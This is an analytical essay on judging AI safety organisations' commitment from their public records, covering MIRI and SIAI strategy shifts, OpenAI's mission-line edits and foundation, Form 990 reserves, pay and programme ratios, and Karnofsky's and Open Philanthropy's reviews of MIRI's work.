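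Researchers can't promise to prove a theorem by a set date, but they can make their goals checkable by publishing a forecast and later comparing it with the results. In MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), the researcher Scott Garrabrant took over from Nate Soares in predicting how much progress MIRI would make in each of its research areas that year. Outsiders can learn from such forecasts even when the research goes badly, because a group that repeatedly overestimates its progress probably understands its problem less well than it thinks.

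Counts of output are easier to produce but less informative. MIRI's *2013 in Review* reported roughly as much public Friendly AI research in 2013 as in all earlier years combined, though it acknowledged that people disagree about what counts as such research. The 2013 output may still have been small if the earlier total was small.

### Telling drift from learning

MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011) lasted 20 months. MIRI kept it online with a note that it was obsolete and that readers should see the 2013 priorities instead. An organisation that abandons a plan may have learnt that the plan was bad, or it may be gradually moving away from its stated goal, which is called mission drift. To help tell these apart, an outsider can check whether the organisation published its reason for the change, whether it admitted any failure of the old method, and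 whether it kept the same goal.

In 2013 MIRI cut its public outreach and turned to mathematical research. MIRI said it was unclear whether more outreach would do much good, and that institutes at Oxford and Cambridge could do it with more prestige. Good research on AI strategy was hard to buy because few people had the necessary knowledge, but mathematicians could work on a clearly stated problem whether or not they shared MIRI's worries. The mathematician Timothy Gowers had commented on one draft result within hours of its release.

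An outsider can test a published reason by comparing it with what the same people told a different audience. At the meeting in October 2013, Muehlhauser again mentioned the better reception from academics and the other groups now doing outreach. He added that technical work attracted more capable people, whom he also wanted to think about strategy, and that some strategic questions could be answered only by trying to design safe systems. Yudkowsky gave a simpler reason, that civilisation was not handling the problem, so MIRI should "just go do it". Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the job. The two leaders emphasised different reasons, but neither contradicted the post.

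These reasons do not establish the motive for the change, because it also suited donors. Muehlhauser had written a year earlier that SIAI's supporters were anxious for a shift to research, and that he had been fighting for one himself. When a change serves both the goal and fundraising, an outsider cannot tell which one motivated it. In MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), Muehlhauser reported more confidence in the new direction and planned further cuts to outreach.

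MIRI began another research programme in 2017. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) explained the programme more fully, along with a decision to keep the results unpublished by default. After that, outsiders could no longer compare most of MIRI's research with its plans and had to rely on MIRI's own account of its progress. In December 2019, MIRI described that progress as steady but the concrete results as disappointing.

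A year later, MIRI reported in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the programme had not worked. Soares, then executive director, wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether to blame their execution, the difficulty of the field or a flaw in the theory. MIRI also reported that some staff were leaving and that it would not hold a formal fundraiser until it had firmer plans to offer donors.

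This admission is the best evidence of commitment in the series. The research was secret, so MIRI could have kept reporting steady progress for years with little risk of being caught. An organisation that cared mainly about donations would have had a strong reason to do so. The lack of a fundraiser is weaker evidence, because MIRI had already received about $6.4 million that year, against expected spending of just over $7.4 million. The admission is also evidence against MIRI's competence, or at least its choice of problem.

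MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) put the same news more mildly, reporting "less concrete progress than we expected". A subscriber who read only the newsletter would have learnt that the work had slowed, but not that its leaders had lost hope in it. This step of the check therefore works best with the longest account available.

MIRI published its next strategy update more than three years later. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Bourgon (2024), the new chief executive, explained that MIRI had changed course during 2023 and now wanted above all to persuade governments to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. His two main reasons were that MIRI had lost most of its hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and that the public and policymakers had taken the danger more seriously than it expected. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* had been the magazine's most-read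 page for a week, and the heads of leading AI companies had signed a statement about the risk of extinction.

Bourgon also admitted technical progress had been small "including at MIRI", and he printed a colleague's dissent in a footnote. The colleague thought research was still MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term, and that technical arguments aimed at regulators and AI companies would do more good than philosophical ones aimed at the public. An organisation that only wanted its change of course to look good would probably have left this out.

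The 2024 strategy reversed MIRI's 2013 cuts to outreach but was consistent with the reasoning behind them. In 2013 MIRI doubted that more outreach would achieve much, but ten years later it had seen officials and the public respond. MIRI published no newsletter from July 2022 until its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), so a donor who relied on the newsletter during that time could have missed the change.

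| MIRI's change | Did it publish a reason? | Did it admit a failure? | Did the goal survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2003: from speeding up AI to making it safe | Yes; Bourgon repeats it | Yes, a basic mistake | Only in its broadest form |
| 2013: from outreach to mathematics | Yes, that April | No; it said that more outreach was of doubtful value | Yes |
| 2017–2018: new research, mostly unpublished | Yes | Older research continued alongside | Yes |
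| 2020: main research programme scaled back | Yes | Yes, plainly | Yes |
| 2023–2024: from research to policy | Yes, some months later | Yes | Yes, though MIRI later reworded it |

The change of about 2003 shows why an outsider should be careful with the last column. According to Bourgon, MIRI's founders set out in 2000 to create smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky then concluded that this was completely wrong. Bourgon also writes that MIRI's goal has always been to ensure that the long-term future goes well. Both statements can be true, but a goal broad enough to cover both speeding AI up and stopping it will survive any change of method. An outsider should therefore ask about the most specific goal the organisation has stated. Dropping that goal does not prove drift, because the organisation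 may have learned something, as MIRI did when its founder found a mistake in the argument for its first aim.

### MIRI's latest plans

MIRI's mission statement has also changed with its strategy. In *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017), the mission was to ensure that smarter-than-human AI "has a positive impact on the world". In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) described it as "addressing the most serious hazards" of such AI. The older wording suggests that someone will build the technology and MIRI will help make it beneficial, while the newer wording suits an organisation that wants governments to stop its development. Bourgon had explained the change of strategy eleven months earlier, so the new wording brought the statement closer to what MIRI was doing.

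In its fundraising appeal of December 2025, MIRI (2025) described its governance strategy as working out how to halt the development of superintelligence, and engaging with policymakers and others who want to respond to the danger. It gave no date or measure for either activity, so an outsider could look for memos and meetings at the end of 2026 but could not say how many would be enough. The communications plans were easier to check. MIRI expected to produce less new content, help other people use its existing content, and spend more time responding to the news. It has since started AI StopWatch, an experimental channel for news and analysis about AI, which fits the plan to respond to the news but is harder to reconcile with the plan to produce less.

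The appeal's only goal with a result, a date and a measure was to raise $6 million by 31 December. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reported that it had raised $3,409,437 including matched donations, a little under 57% of the target. MIRI said plainly that it had missed the goal, and called the total the strongest fundraising result in its history. As in 2011, readers could score one of MIRI's supporting goals to the dollar but had no agreed way to score the work the money was for.

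### OpenAI's changing mission line

OpenAI's filings allow a similar comparison. Its application for tax exemption was dated 1 September 2016, and the IRS approved it that November. The Associated Press obtained the application and reported on it in 2024. According to TRT World's version of the story, OpenAI told the IRS that it planned to train an AI agent to solve many different games and to build a robot for housework, and that it had no plans for joint ventures with for-profit companies. ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* quotes its statement that it "does not plan to play any role in developing commercial products or equipment". OpenAI also meant to make its research freely available.

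OpenAI now sells some of the world's best-known AI products. Its spokesperson said that the mission had stayed constant and that OpenAI believed the best way to accomplish it was to develop products, many of them free, that help people solve problems. She said commercial partnerships had helped too.

Tax returns cover the years between, because US nonprofits must briefly describe their mission on Form 990. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares OpenAI's wording for every year from 2016 to 2024.

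| Return for | What OpenAI wrote or changed |
|---|---|
| 2016 | To advance "digital intelligence" for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"; to help the world build safe AI; to share its plans openly |
| 2018 | Dropped the sentence about building AI as part of a larger community and sharing plans |
| 2020 | Cut "as a whole" after "humanity" |
| 2021 | Replaced "digital intelligence" with "general-purpose artificial intelligence"; said that it would develop and deploy safe AI itself |
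| 2022 | Added "safely" before "benefits humanity" |
| 2023 | No change |
| 2024 | Cut the whole text to ensuring that "artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" |

The last change drew attention in early 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the word "safely" had been in every earlier return. Willison's comparison shows that OpenAI added it only in the return for 2022, although all the earlier versions mentioned safe AI in some form. A reader of Fortune's report would think that OpenAI had removed a founding promise rather than a word that had been there for two years.

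Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability, argued in The Conversation that the deletion is a sign that OpenAI is putting profits before the safety of its products. He pointed out that it coincided with OpenAI's restructuring, and that OpenAI removed the phrase about financial return at the same time. He also argued that the public will find it harder to hold the boards of the nonprofit and the company accountable for safety if neither mission includes it. He acknowledged that OpenAI still mentions safety when it discusses the mission on its website.

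There are good reasons to doubt that the deletion marks a change of mind. In April 2025, Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025) opposed the restructuring and quoted OpenAI's articles of incorporation, its founding legal document, against it. The purpose clause already had the short wording, seven months before OpenAI signed the return for 2024. OpenAI had also used more than one version at the same time. Its *Form 990* (2024), which Sam Altman signed on 13 November 2024, included the word "safely" in the mission line. Six weeks later, OpenAI (2024) gave the mission in the short form in a post about its structure.

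OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 still refers to AI that "safely benefits humanity" further down, in the description of its programmes. OpenAI would have made the same cut to the mission line whether it wanted the line to match the articles or wanted to drop the promise.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of committed organisations and 30% of uncommitted ones would cut a word like "safely" from their mission statement during a restructuring. An outsider who thought there was a 60% chance that OpenAI was committed should then lower the estimate to 50%, a real but modest change. An outsider who gave OpenAI little credit for adding "safely" in 2022, because adding a word is easy, should not conclude much from its removal.

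The exemption application is stronger evidence, because OpenAI described a specific plan in it and then did something else. A donor who relied on the application would have misjudged what OpenAI became. This doesn't prove that the founders misled the IRS, since they may have meant what they wrote in 2016. OpenAI has published a reason for the change, as MIRI did for its own. *Our structure* explains that OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to help it scale its research and deployment. But in her reply, the spokesperson did not admit that the original plan had failed. The mission she called constant is also the broad one, which would fit a free research laboratory or a company with billions in sales equally well.

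The phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" was more specific, and an outsider could have tested it against events. It stayed in the mission line through the tax return for 2023, although OpenAI had created a subsidiary in 2019 to raise money from investors. Anyone who relied on the mission line to follow OpenAI's priorities would have seen no change in 2019, and would not have seen the phrase disappear until November 2025.

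## Reading the financial disclosures

Outsiders can learn from a plan what an organisation means to do, and from its accounts what it paid for. For an American nonprofit, the most detailed account that anyone can obtain is usually Form 990. OpenAI's much-edited mission line is one entry on it. The rest is mostly figures, in twelve numbered parts followed by lettered schedules that an organisation attaches when they apply to it. An examiner who wants to know about priorities can read them in this order:

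| What to read | Where it is | What it can reveal about priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue and reserves | Parts VIII and X, Schedule A | How much the organisation depends on large gifts, and how long it could afford to refuse money with conditions attached |
| Programme descriptions | Part III, Schedule C for lobbying | Which activities it counts as its charitable work, and what the largest ones cost |
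| Spending by function | Part IX | How it divides its costs between programmes, management and fundraising |
| Pay | Part VII, Schedule J | Whom it pays most, and whether that has changed |
| Related organisations and insiders | Part IV, Schedules L and R | Whether important work or money lies outside the return |
| Governance answers | Part VI | Whether anyone independent could overrule the managers |
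| Notes | Part XI, Schedules D and O | Why figures that look wrong may be right |

Before any of this, it helps to check that the net assets add up. Net assets are what an organisation owns minus what it owes. The figure at the start of the year, plus revenue and minus expenses, should equal the figure at the end of the year. If it doesn't, the notes should explain the difference.

### What Reinhart found in the Singularity Institute's returns

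Brandon Reinhart did this sum for the Singularity Institute's (SIAI's) returns for 2002 to 2009. In *SIAI* he lists two filing errors and a theft. The smaller error was in the 2004 return, which gave the closing balance as $32,445.76 instead of $32,450.41. He put it down to a typing mistake, because SIAI started 2005 with the correct figure. (He gives the difference as $4.86, but it is $4.65 by his own figures.) The larger error was in the 2006 return, which gave an opening balance of $95,105 instead of $165,284. The gap of $70,179 was close to the $72,000 or so that SIAI had reported for its programmes in 2005, and Reinhart concluded that SIAI had not fully included those costs elsewhere on the form. Later returns agreed with his sums, and he was satisfied that no money was missing.

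SIAI reported that $118,803 was stolen in 2009, about 22% of that year's budget of $541,080. Readers of Reinhart's post wanted to know how it had happened, and one asked for the police report and the contract with the contractor involved. Another commenter said that board members could now watch the bank accounts online and went through the transactions at monthly meetings, and that SIAI had pressed criminal charges to deter others. None of this was in the figures Reinhart had copied.

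A thief can rob a committed organisation as easily as an uncommitted one, so the loss is evidence about competence rather than commitment. The evidence is fairly strong, because a small charity that loses a fifth of its budget was probably not monitoring its bank account. SIAI's reporting of the theft counts slightly in its favour, though omitting it would have meant signing a false return. Filers must now state in Part VI whether they became aware of a significant diversion of assets during the year, so an examiner no longer has to infer a theft from the figures.

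Reinhart's figures show that SIAI depended on a few people. In 2007, Peter Thiel gave $125,000, Robert F. Zahra Jr $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000, which together made up most of the public's support that year. SIAI had less than a year's spending in reserve, so it would have had to cut its work if one or two such donors had left. An organisation in that position has good reason to keep its largest donors happy. The returns do not show whether any donor asked for something or whether SIAI agreed.

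Pay was easy to misread in SIAI's returns. SIAI paid Eliezer Yudkowsky through research grants from 2002 to 2005 and reported his pay as salary only from 2006. Anyone who read only the salary line for the earlier years would have thought he was unpaid. The 2009 return listed his salary as about $95,000, well above the roughly $70,000 Reinhart had expected. Yudkowsky explained that the payroll company had paid his first month's salary for 2010 in the 2009 tax year, and that his actual salary had stayed roughly constant from 2008 to 2010.

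That explanation can be tested because, as Reinhart noted, the next return should be a month short. If $95,000 covered thirteen months, a normal year's pay was about $88,000, and the 2010 return should show about $80,000 for eleven months. An outsider who compared only the 2008 and 2009 returns might have accused Yudkowsky of taking a raise he never got.

Reinhart thought SIAI's finances were sound and its spending efficient, but concluded that tax documents "can only tell us so much". He wanted SIAI to itemise its programme costs, which the law did not require, and to say more about what its researchers were doing.

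### MIRI's reserves in 2024

By 2024 the same organisation, now called MIRI, was spending about twelve times as much as in 2009. Its return for 2024, signed on 7 November 2025, shows revenue of $1,534,913, expenses of $6,508,701 and year-end net assets of $15,242,215. Only $595,907 of the revenue came from donations, while $894,015 came from investments. Treating all the revenue as donations would make donors' support look more than two and a half times as large as it was.

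The deficit of nearly $5 million does not look alarming alongside the earlier years' accounts. The figures below come from ProPublica, except for the last column, which divides net assets by that year's expenses.

| Year | Contributions | Expenses | Net assets at year end | Years of spending covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $7.63 million | $7.72 million | $9.56 million | 1.2 |
| 2021 | $25.77 million | $6.81 million | $29.61 million | 4.4 |
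| 2022 | $1.60 million | $5.33 million | $23.76 million | 4.5 |
| 2023 | $1.20 million | $6.88 million | $19.66 million | 2.9 |
| 2024 | $0.60 million | $6.51 million | $15.24 million | 2.3 |

MIRI received an enormous sum in 2021 and lived on it for the next three years. Its runway, the time its reserves would last, depends on what one assumes about income:

- With no income at all, $15.24 million ÷ $6.51 million a year = about 2.3 years.
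- At the 2024 deficit, $15.24 million ÷ $4.97 million a year = about 3.1 years.

Both figures may be too optimistic, because donors had restricted at least $6.25 million of the reserves to particular purposes or periods. MIRI could therefore spend at most $8.99 million freely, enough for about 17 months at the 2024 rate. Restricted money can still pay for work that fits the restriction, so the runway for MIRI's existing plans probably lies in between. An office lease makes up about $428,000 of MIRI's $1.25 million in liabilities. Net assets already allow for this debt, but a lease is harder to cut than travel spending if money runs short.

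The return was also out of date by the time MIRI signed it, because another ten months of spending had passed. If the deficit stayed the same, the reserves would have fallen to about $10.3 million by the end of 2025. The 2025 audit on MIRI's website is a better source for the current position.

Having enough money for three years does not prove that an organisation is committed to its goal, but it makes commitment easier because the organisation can turn down a donor who wants something else. MIRI had this freedom from 2021 and was losing it by the end of 2024. Spending the money quickly could equally mean that a group believes time is short or that it has grown used to a larger budget and cannot raise enough to sustain it.

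In Schedule A, a charity of MIRI's type normally has to show that at least a third of its support over five years came from the general public, with each donor's gifts counting towards this only up to 2% of the total. MIRI's figure for 2020 to 2024 was 66%, but the calculation includes only $5.31 million of the $25.77 million in gifts it received in 2021. Filers must leave out "unusual grants", and MIRI presumably put the remaining $20.46 million in that category. That amount is more than all its other gifts from those five years combined. An examiner who quoted the 66% without checking the 2021 figure would badly underestimate MIRI's dependence on large donors.

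### What MIRI spent the money on

In Part III, MIRI divided its charitable work into two programmes, research ($3,249,354, or about 50% of all its spending) and outreach ($1,758,513, or about 27%). Much of the research was policy work, so the larger research figure is consistent with the priority MIRI had given to policy and communication since that January. MIRI defined this research as technical work "in service of AI governance goals", and the papers it listed include one on how countries could verify an international agreement about AI.

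The description mentions none of MIRI's older mathematical research. Scott Garrabrant, who had published forecasts for that research in 2018, was one of MIRI's best-paid employees in 2024, but an outsider cannot tell from the return what he was working on. Programme totals can show a large shift between activities, but an organisation that wanted to keep paying for an unpopular project could easily report it under a broad heading.

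On the separate schedule for lobbying, MIRI reported no spending in 2021 or 2022, then $232,701 in 2023 and $56,933 in 2024. The fall is surprising because 2024 was the first full year of a strategy aimed at governments, and MIRI was far below the $475,435 it could spend on lobbying without being taxed. However, American tax law counts only attempts to influence legislation as lobbying, so a briefing for officials on the dangers of AI may not count if it takes no position on a bill. The figures are consistent with MIRI talking to governments more and about particular bills less, but they do not establish that this happened.

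MIRI also restated its charitable purpose on the return. The last item listed is to "implement a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane, stable goals", as necessary. When MIRI signed the return, it was trying to persuade governments to stop anyone from building such a thing. The list also includes advice to "leasers", presumably a typo for "leaders". MIRI had almost certainly copied the text from earlier returns without rereading it. The copying makes the text poor evidence of a secret plan to build AI, and is a reason to be careful with the wording of any organisation's return, including OpenAI's.

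### What the programme ratio leaves out

Part IX divides every expense among programmes, management and fundraising. Donors and charity raters often reduce the result to the programme ratio, the share of spending assigned to programmes.

| Function | MIRI's spending in 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Programmes | $5,007,867 | 76.9% |
| Management | $1,478,404 | 22.7% |
| Fundraising | $22,430 | 0.3% |

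A ratio of 77% would reassure a donor who feared that MIRI spent its money on offices and fundraising, but it is much less useful for judging whether MIRI puts safety first. A dollar spent on a worthless paper raises the ratio as much as a dollar spent on a brilliant one. If MIRI had paid its researchers another $1 million for the same work, the ratio would have risen to 80%. An audit makes the other figures more reliable but lowers the ratio, because auditors' fees count as a management cost.

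The ratio also depends on how staff classify their own time. MIRI paid $3.13 million to a group that includes its officers and other senior staff, and assigned $2.70 million of this to programmes, $419,488 to management and $14,169 to fundraising. If a chief executive spends a morning explaining MIRI's policy ideas to a wealthy supporter, an honest bookkeeper could reasonably record that time as outreach, management or fundraising. If MIRI had assigned all of the group's management time to programmes, the ratio would have been 83%, even if everyone had done the same work.

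Accounting researchers have found that nonprofits get this division wrong, often in ways that make them look better. In *Expense Misreporting in Nonprofit Organizations* (2006), Krishnan, Yetman and Yetman studied charities that received donations but reported no fundraising costs, and concluded that at least some of these zeros were misreported. Keating, Parsons and Roberts tested reporting more directly in *Misreporting Fundraising* (2008). Some US states require charities to report campaigns run by hired telemarketers, and the researchers compared these reports with the same charities' federal tax returns, Form 990. They found that charities often failed to report the telemarketing costs properly on the returns. Some of the errors may have been innocent, since small charities often lack trained accountants.

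These studies covered nonprofits in general, so they do not show that AI safety groups misreport their costs, but they do suggest checking a very small fundraising figure. MIRI reported $22,430 in fundraising costs for 2024, all but $706 of it for staff pay and related costs. That is plausible for a year when MIRI was drawing on its reserves and received little in donations. A similar figure would be much less plausible for 2025, when MIRI ran a campaign to raise $6 million. If the 2025 return shows one, a donor should ask who wrote the appeals and how MIRI recorded their time.

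### Pay, governance and the notes

MIRI's highest-paid employee in 2024 was Yudkowsky, who chaired the board and received $599,970. ProPublica's summaries show that his pay roughly tripled from $188,233 in 2022 to $573,477 in 2023. His 2024 pay was about 9% of what MIRI spent. It was also slightly more than that year's donations, but this means little because MIRI was paying its staff out of gifts from earlier years.

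Yudkowsky's modest salary in the years that Reinhart examined was some evidence of commitment. A salary of $600,000 is weaker evidence than one of $88,000, but it may still be some evidence, because AI companies pay some people far more. MIRI had already paid a similar amount to Edward Kmett, an employee with no seat on the board, who received $599,902 in 2021. The return does not include a reason for Yudkowsky's increase. The payroll error of 2009 is a good reason to ask MIRI for an explanation before drawing a conclusion, although a payroll error is less likely to explain two high years in a row.

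A summary of a tax return can mislead even when the return itself does not. According to ProPublica, "executive compensation" rose from 19% of MIRI's expenses in 2023 to 48% in 2024, which could suggest that managers had given themselves large raises. But total wages for all staff, including executives, rose by only about 4%. Yudkowsky, the president, the chief executive and his deputy were paid about $1.27 million in 2024, far less than the $3.13 million on the executive line. MIRI had evidently moved many ordinary employees onto that line. An examiner can find this in a few minutes by adding up the pay listed for each named person.

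The columns for other compensation are also worth reading. Garrabrant received $296,735 in reported pay and another $222,834 in benefits and deferred pay, up from $26,856 in that column the year before. Abram Demski, another researcher, had $132,111 in the same column. MIRI left the pay schedule's space for explanations empty. For Nate Soares, MIRI's president, other compensation is $10,635 in Part VII but $30,635 in Schedule J. One of these figures probably has a mistyped digit, similar to the slip Reinhart found in the 2004 return.

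The main pay column shows nothing for MIRI's chief financial officer, Jimmy Rintjema. His $117,221 is listed under other compensation, and the same amount appears in the schedule for activities abroad as a payment to one contractor elsewhere in North America for administrative services. Nothing about this is improper, but it shows why an examiner should search the whole document for a figure before deciding that somebody works for free.

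MIRI attached neither Schedule R, which lists related organisations, nor Schedule L, which covers loans to insiders and business dealings with them. The figures for spending and pay therefore seem to cover all of MIRI's work.

In its governance answers, MIRI reported five voting board members, three of them independent. "Independent" here mainly means that the organisation does not employ the director or do significant business with them, so an independent director can still be a close friend of the chief executive. MIRI also stated that the board compared officers' pay with industry salaries, and that members with a conflict of interest left the discussion and did not vote. If MIRI followed this procedure, Yudkowsky did not vote on his own salary. The answers describe only the procedure, so an outsider cannot learn from them which salaries the board used for comparison or whether anyone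 objected.

The notes also explain differences between the return and the audit. MIRI's audited revenue for 2024 was $2,065,433, about a third more than on the tax return. Most of the difference is $558,101 in unrealised gains, which are increases in the value of investments MIRI hasn't sold. Auditors count these gains as revenue, while the tax form lists them separately in Part XI. The gains also complete the sum recommended above, since $19,657,902 at the start of 2024, minus the deficit of $4,973,788, plus the gains, is exactly $15,242,215.

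In ProPublica's summary, MIRI's net assets at the end of 2022 are $2.43 million lower than its revenue and expenses would imply, a gap about twenty times the size of the 2009 theft. The most likely explanation is a fall in the value of its investments, which an examiner can check in Part XI of the full return.

### Why OpenAI's nonprofit is harder to read

These methods work for MIRI because its own return covers nearly everything it does. OpenAI's nonprofit moved most of its work to the for-profit subsidiary it created in 2019. The nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). Someone who saw only those expenses would have thought OpenAI was shrinking, just as it was starting to grow into one of the world's most valuable companies. An outsider therefore has to check early for related organisations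 and find out what they do before using the spending figures.

In 2024 the nonprofit received only $4,433 in contributions and gave away $7.6 million. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) names two of the grants, $1 million to an AI safety fund at the Meridian Institute and $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for research on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Together they were about a quarter of the total.

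The return for 2025 looks quite different, because OpenAI completed its restructuring in October of that year. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26% in the company. The New York Times obtained the return and reported on it on 1 December 2026. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the report at length:

| OpenAI Foundation, 2025 | Amount |
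|---|---|
| Funds on hand at the start of the year | about $14 million |
| Shares in the company at the end of the year | about $140.2 billion |
| Rights to further shares | about $26.8 billion |
| Grants during the year, to over 200 organisations | about $41 million |

The OpenAI Foundation gave away about 25 cents for every $1,000 it held at the end of the year. It is not a private foundation, so it is exempt from the US rule that generally requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year. On $167 billion, that would be more than $8 billion. A critic could still easily present the foundation's ratio of giving to assets as proof that OpenAI's charity is a sham.

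Judging the foundation by its ratio of grants to assets would be unfair for 2025. It held its new stake for only about two months, and the stake consists of shares in an unlisted company, which it cannot spend like cash. Its $41 million in grants is generous compared with the $14 million it had at the start of the year. The ratio also depends on OpenAI's value, so it would double if the company lost half its value, even if the foundation gave nothing more.

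The same figures can also make the foundation look better than it should to someone who cares about AI safety. Grants rose more than fivefold between 2024 and 2025, but Observer reports that $40.5 million, nearly the whole 2025 total, went to 208 nonprofits through an initiative for community-based organisations. Such grants may do a lot of good, but they are not evidence that the foundation puts reducing the risks of advanced AI first. The headline about the country's largest charity isn't evidence of this either, since the foundation became rich because investors expect the company to make money.

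Before the 2025 figures came out, Brian Mittendorf, a professor of accounting at Ohio State University who specialises in nonprofits, told WTOP News that the tax forms were poorly suited to showing what OpenAI does and how far that serves its charitable mission. People tend to ask whether the wealth goes to charitable ends, he said, but it matters just as much "whether the product they are developing is serving humanity as they envisioned". The foundation's grants are a small part of the good it does if OpenAI's products make the world safer, and no plausible amount of grants would compensate if the products make the world more dangerous. Either way, the most important facts are about the company's conduct, which the foundation does not report on Form 990.

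The return can still be used to check narrower promises about money. In March 2026 the foundation pledged to grant at least $1 billion over the following year for health research, making society more resilient to AI, and easing AI's effects on jobs and children. By December it had approved commitments of $1 billion in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the same filing. Approved commitments may not have been paid yet, and the foundation set no deadline for its earlier promise of $25 billion. When the 2026 return is published, outsiders will be able to add up what the foundation paid that year and see how much went to AI safety work.

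## Judging whether the work serves the goal

MIRI's tax return for 2024 records about $3.2 million of spending on research, but nobody can learn from it whether that research made advanced AI any safer. To judge this, an outsider has to examine the work itself:

1. List what the organisation produced in a given period, including events, training and software as well as papers.
2. Estimate the effort behind each item. A specialist can often say whether a graduate student could have done it in a month.
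3. Write down every step by which the item is supposed to reduce the risk, preferably in the organisation's own words.
4. Ask people outside the organisation whether solving the problem would help and, as a separate question, how much of it the organisation has solved.

The third step is easy for some kinds of work. In a 2011 conversation with Karnofsky, Tallinn said he would like to see "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that shut an AI down if it strays from expected behaviour. A developer installs the tripwire, the AI misbehaves, and the tripwire stops it. A conference has a longer path to the goal, because someone has to attend, take the danger more seriously, and later do something useful about it. The organisation should at least be able to name a few people who did.

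Whether the work serves the goal is better evidence of an organisation's competence and effect than of its commitment. But if staff keep choosing work they cannot connect to the goal, that is evidence of weak commitment, especially if the work is more pleasant or easier to fund.

### Karnofsky's assessment of 2012

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell wrote a long critique comparing the Singularity Institute's (SI's) activities with its goal. A reader reposted the part about the organisation itself as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute critique* (2012). Karnofsky used only information that SI had made public, so a donor with enough time could have checked his reasoning.

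SI wanted to build a "Friendly" AI or develop a theory that would help others build one, but it seemed to spend most of its time on other things. The core staff wrote Less Wrong posts and taught rationality, Yudkowsky was apparently working on popular books, and the number of publications per person looked low. Karnofsky considered the possible justification that SI was making people more rational so that more of them would eventually support its mission. He argued that this would make it even more important to test whether SI's staff had any special insight into rationality, and he saw no such tests.

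He also thought SI resisted feedback loops, meaning results its staff could use to judge whether they were succeeding. In its 2011 plan, SI committed to basic tasks, such as designing a new website, and to vague ones, such as publishing more papers. He suggested several remedies, including seeking endorsements from impressive people. SI's supporters had pointed him to Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but he gathered from their talks that both disagreed with SI about AI. Clear, on-the-record statements from them would have shifted his view somewhat. Outsiders can likewise check what any famous supporter has said about an organisation's specific claims.

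The 2009 theft added to Karnofsky's doubts about SI's competence. He had few doubts about its commitment, and praised "their sincere wish to do whatever they can to help the world". But he would have been extremely wary of funding SI even if he had fully accepted its mission and known of no other group pursuing it.

Luke Muehlhauser, SI's executive director, conceded much of this. He agreed that SI's arguments were often vague and that it had not tried very hard to get endorsements. He also thought that people at SI, including himself, had often overestimated their own rationality. When he took over and phoned SI's advisers, most said that nobody from SI had ever asked for their advice.

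But he didn't accept that the activities were disconnected from the goal. A research team would need at least a few million dollars a year, he wrote, and a pool of people concerned about AI risk large enough to include some exceptional mathematicians. SI had neither, so it first had to build a supporting community through Less Wrong, its annual conference and Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. He thought commercial products would distract SI from its mission. He wanted tight feedback loops where feasible, but pointed out that they are hard to find for a group making forecasts 30 years ahead.

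Yudkowsky admitted that he had lacked the ability to run the organisation and had known it. Karnofsky had suggested that SI's work might not apply to advanced AI. SI seemed to be preparing for AI that acts on its own, but advanced AI might work as a tool, like Google Maps, which suggests a route and leaves the driving to a person. Yudkowsky replied to this at greater length, arguing that a safe tool would need much the same experts. If a tool proposed a DNA sequence as a cure for cancer, people could not check the claim by reading the sequence. They would have to know that the mathematics inside the tool was aimed at the right thing.

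Karnofsky replied that his criticisms had less force if SI's mission was simply to reduce the risks of AI by any useful means. But while a donor can hold a group with a narrow mission to specific results, trust in a group with a broad mission has to rest on its general record. An organisation that defends an odd activity by broadening its mission therefore needs a more impressive record.

Muehlhauser's defence also implied that SI would turn to research once it had the money and the people. It did so in 2013, which is some evidence that he meant what he said. But it did not wait until it had a few million dollars a year. According to MIRI, its 2014 budget was $950,000. Either the leaders wanted to do the research so much that they started early, or lack of money had never been as good a reason to wait as Muehlhauser suggested.

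### Open Philanthropy's review of 2016

By 2016 Karnofsky was also executive director of Open Philanthropy and had changed his mind about part of his critique. Open Philanthropy was considering a grant to MIRI and found its work "especially difficult to evaluate", so it arranged a much more thorough review.

MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. All came from Agent Foundations, its programme of mathematical research into how a highly reliable AI would reason. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff, because it wanted to know what additional researchers might contribute. It also wanted to avoid older work that one of its technical advisers, Paul Christiano, might have helped to write.

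The other three advisers were Dario Amodei, Christopher Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. Each written paper was read by two of the four advisers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student, although its account of who read which paper adds up to only seven outside reviews. Daniel Dewey, its programme officer for AI risk, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda and its relevance to safety. Open Philanthropy's staff and advisers then met for a day to discuss their findings.

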